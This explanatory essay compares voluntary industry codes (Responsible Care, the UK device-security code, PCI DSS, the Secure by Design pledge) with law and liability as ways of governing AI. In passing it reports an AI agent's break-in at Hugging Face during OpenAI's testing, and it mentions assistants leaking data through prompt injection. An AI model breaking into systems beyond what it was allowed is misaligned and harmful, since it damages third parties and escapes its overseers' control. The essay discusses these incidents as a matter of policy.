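In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of six codes with more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

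The codes called for companies to reduce their pollution but didn't specify by how much. Companies assessed their own compliance and didn't need outside verification. By the time of the first large study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply, and one of its board members described the approach as persuasion without enforcement.

That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used emissions reports that US law required from larger plants. It covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of industry, so that a large dye factory was not compared directly with a small oxygen bottler. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

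Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same branch, which fits adverse selection. In the simpler analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies. The study is fairly good evidence that Responsible Care didn't make its members improve faster, and weaker evidence that it made them improve more slowly.

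The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members' pace did not change. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

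The study has acknowledged limits. Its models explained only a little of the variation between companies. Members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly. The data covered pollution but not accidents, which had originally frightened the public.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that the industry resisted changing Responsible Care at first, but later added outside verification and a system for disciplining and helping companies that didn't comply. He says newer research "seems to suggest" that these reforms worked, and that it found members more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic chemicals. King is cautious about the evidence, but he is describing the success of reforms that he credits partly to his own study. The programme remained uneven abroad. *Voluntary Codes*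 notes that many countries' chemical associations did not make it a condition of membership.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear plant operators set up to inspect one another. Earlier researchers had judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, who barely competed on price, and its self-regulation was backed by a government regulator that could impose binding rules. The institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

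King and Lenox could measure all this only because the law made plants report their emissions. AI companies have no general duty to count leaks, wrong refusals or successful prompt injections, so nobody could repeat the study on firms that adopt EN 304 223.

### Household devices, payment cards and a software pledge

The UK has already taken one voluntary security code most of the way to law. In October 2018 it published 13 guidelines for internet-connected household devices such as cameras and baby monitors. ETSI turned them into a European Standard in 2020, as it later did with the AI code. One guideline was that manufacturers should give researchers a public way to report flaws. Annual surveys of more than 300 manufacturers for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found such a reporting channel at about 10% of them in 2018 and about 27% in 2022.

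That is real progress, but after four years nearly three-quarters of manufacturers still lacked something that requires little more than a web page and somebody to read the messages. The surveys also had no comparison group, and by early 2020 the government had announced that it would legislate, so some of the later improvement may have come from firms preparing for the law.

The law took effect on 29 April 2024, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It covers three of the code's 13 guidelines and weakens one of them, since manufacturers must now only state how long they will keep their software updated, whereas the code asked them to actually update it. The move from voluntary code to law took five and a half years. At the same pace, part of the UK's AI code would become compulsory in the summer of 2030.

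Private contracts can enforce security rules without legislation. Since 2004, the payment card networks have required businesses that handle card data to follow a shared security standard, PCI DSS. A network can fine the bank that processes a shop's payments, and the bank passes the fine on to the shop. A shop that keeps breaking the rules can lose the ability to take cards, a threat few shops can ignore.

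Even so, many businesses don't fully comply. Verizon, which sells assessments against the standard, reported that about 55% of the organisations it examined met every requirement in 2016, 28% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. Its customers are not a random sample, and missing one control out of hundreds counts as a failure. Passing an assessment doesn't guarantee security either. The American retailer Target received its certificate in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it.

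The networks had a clearer success when they changed who paid for fraud. From October 2015, American shops that couldn't read chip cards were generally liable for counterfeit fraud that a chip reader would have stopped. Visa reported that by December 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76% at shops that had upgraded. Total losses fell by less, because some criminals switched to online fraud, which chips don't prevent. The rule still dealt directly with the externality by making shops pay for fraud they could have prevented.

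The closest precedent for the White House accord is the Secure by Design pledge, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, launched in May 2024. It started with 68 software companies, and more than 250 eventually signed. They promised a good-faith effort to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as wider use of multi-factor authentication and fewer default passwords. Each company chose how to measure its progress and faced no penalty for making none. Several published detailed accounts of improvements, but nobody seems to have compared the signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, so it's unclear whether the pledge led to the improvements or attracted companies that already planned them.

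None of the four cases matches AI exactly.

| Case | How it resembles AI | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Outsiders suffer much of the harm; one company's accident damages the others; the codes had no pass marks | Larger plants had to report emissions by law, so outsiders could measure results |
| Household devices | The same route from a UK code to an ETSI standard; many small manufacturers; buyers can't judge security | An inspector can check for a default password in minutes, but not for resistance to prompt injection |
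| Payment cards | A few suppliers could set terms for a great many firms | Banks lose money from fraud and can count it; a model supplier loses little when a customer's assistant leaks an address |
| Secure by Design pledge | Some of the same companies; public goals without penalties | Most of the goals had well-known solutions, while prompt injection has no complete fix |

The payment-card comparison is probably the most useful for the refund shop, which depends on a model supplier much as it depends on its bank. The nuclear institute is a closer parallel for the largest laboratories, because there are few of them and an accident at one would hurt them all. But the laboratories compete fiercely, and no federal regulator in the United States enforces their promises.

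### The case for self-regulation

Trump defends the accord by arguing that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. If so, the developers' own staff are in the best position to find problems, and the accord gives them a formal role and a route to the board. A director who has received a written warning can't easily claim ignorance later. The accord also took effect at once, while Congress has yet to pass any of its frontier AI bills. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

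The argument from complexity applies to voluntary audits as well as regulation, because a hired auditor will face the same difficulty as a government inspector. The accord's signatories also disagree with some of its defenders about how much it settles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it only "a start" and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also described it as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks says the companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text acknowledges that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

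The Ditchley Foundation offers the Dumfries House Principles as a way to ask the right questions when AI creates a dilemma that no rule covers, and says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. People can agree on values before they agree on rules, and these principles brought together competitors who rarely agree in public. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now have to put the principles into practice and make clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Until that happens, two companies could cite the same principle to justify opposite decisions about a release.

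### The case for rules

The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants lawmakers to focus on risks that have already caused harm. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues argue that new legislation should close gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security. Such rules would be comparatively easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a test environment had a route to the internet, or whether anybody was watching the alerts, without judging how intelligent the model is. Companies would also find them hard to oppose, because the precautions are so familiar. But a law based on past incidents may not cover new kinds, and the EFF's critics worry most about harms so large that the law should address them before they happen.

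Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for governments to have powers to act before harm occurs. They would have to test the most advanced models before release, building on standards that industry has already developed but keeping the final say over requirements and decisions. For other dangerous abilities, legislation would allow a series of steps, from demands for information and testing to, if necessary, limits on computing power. Much of the content of the rules would then come from voluntary practice, but the state would make them binding.

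A test before release would have come too late to stop the July break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. Microsoft partly addresses this by proposing limits that would apply during development to AI research run without meaningful human direction. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in compulsory testing, because it sells security and cloud services and can afford the tests more easily than a start-up can. However, a rule confined to the most advanced models would exempt most start-ups. It would also exempt the refund shop, so the proposal does little about ordinary AI products.

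Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, appealed to Congress on 4 December. LaCasse reports that he wants a separate AI regulator and compulsory safety disclosures.

Other critics give the courts priority over the regulator, or at least an equal role. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, says that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm, because the public now bears the costs. Unlike a checklist, liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of, because the company must pay for whatever damage it does. Liability also covers firms of every size, including competitors that never adopted a code.

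Liability works less well when victims can't prove who harmed them, when each loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit, or when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Courts are also slow. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and the plaintiffs argue that the company can't use its agents' autonomy as an excuse. A ruling on this could matter to every developer of agents, but it may be years away.

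In the meantime, companies have to guess which precautions a court will expect. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The prospect of being sued gives companies a reason to spend more on safety, but the uncertainty may lead them to spend the money on the wrong precautions or on lawyers. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by protecting firms that follow a named code, as Ohio does for data breaches. That would give even reluctant firms a reason to adopt the code, but if the code had no pass marks, the law could also protect a shop that had tested its assistant on only 20 receipts.
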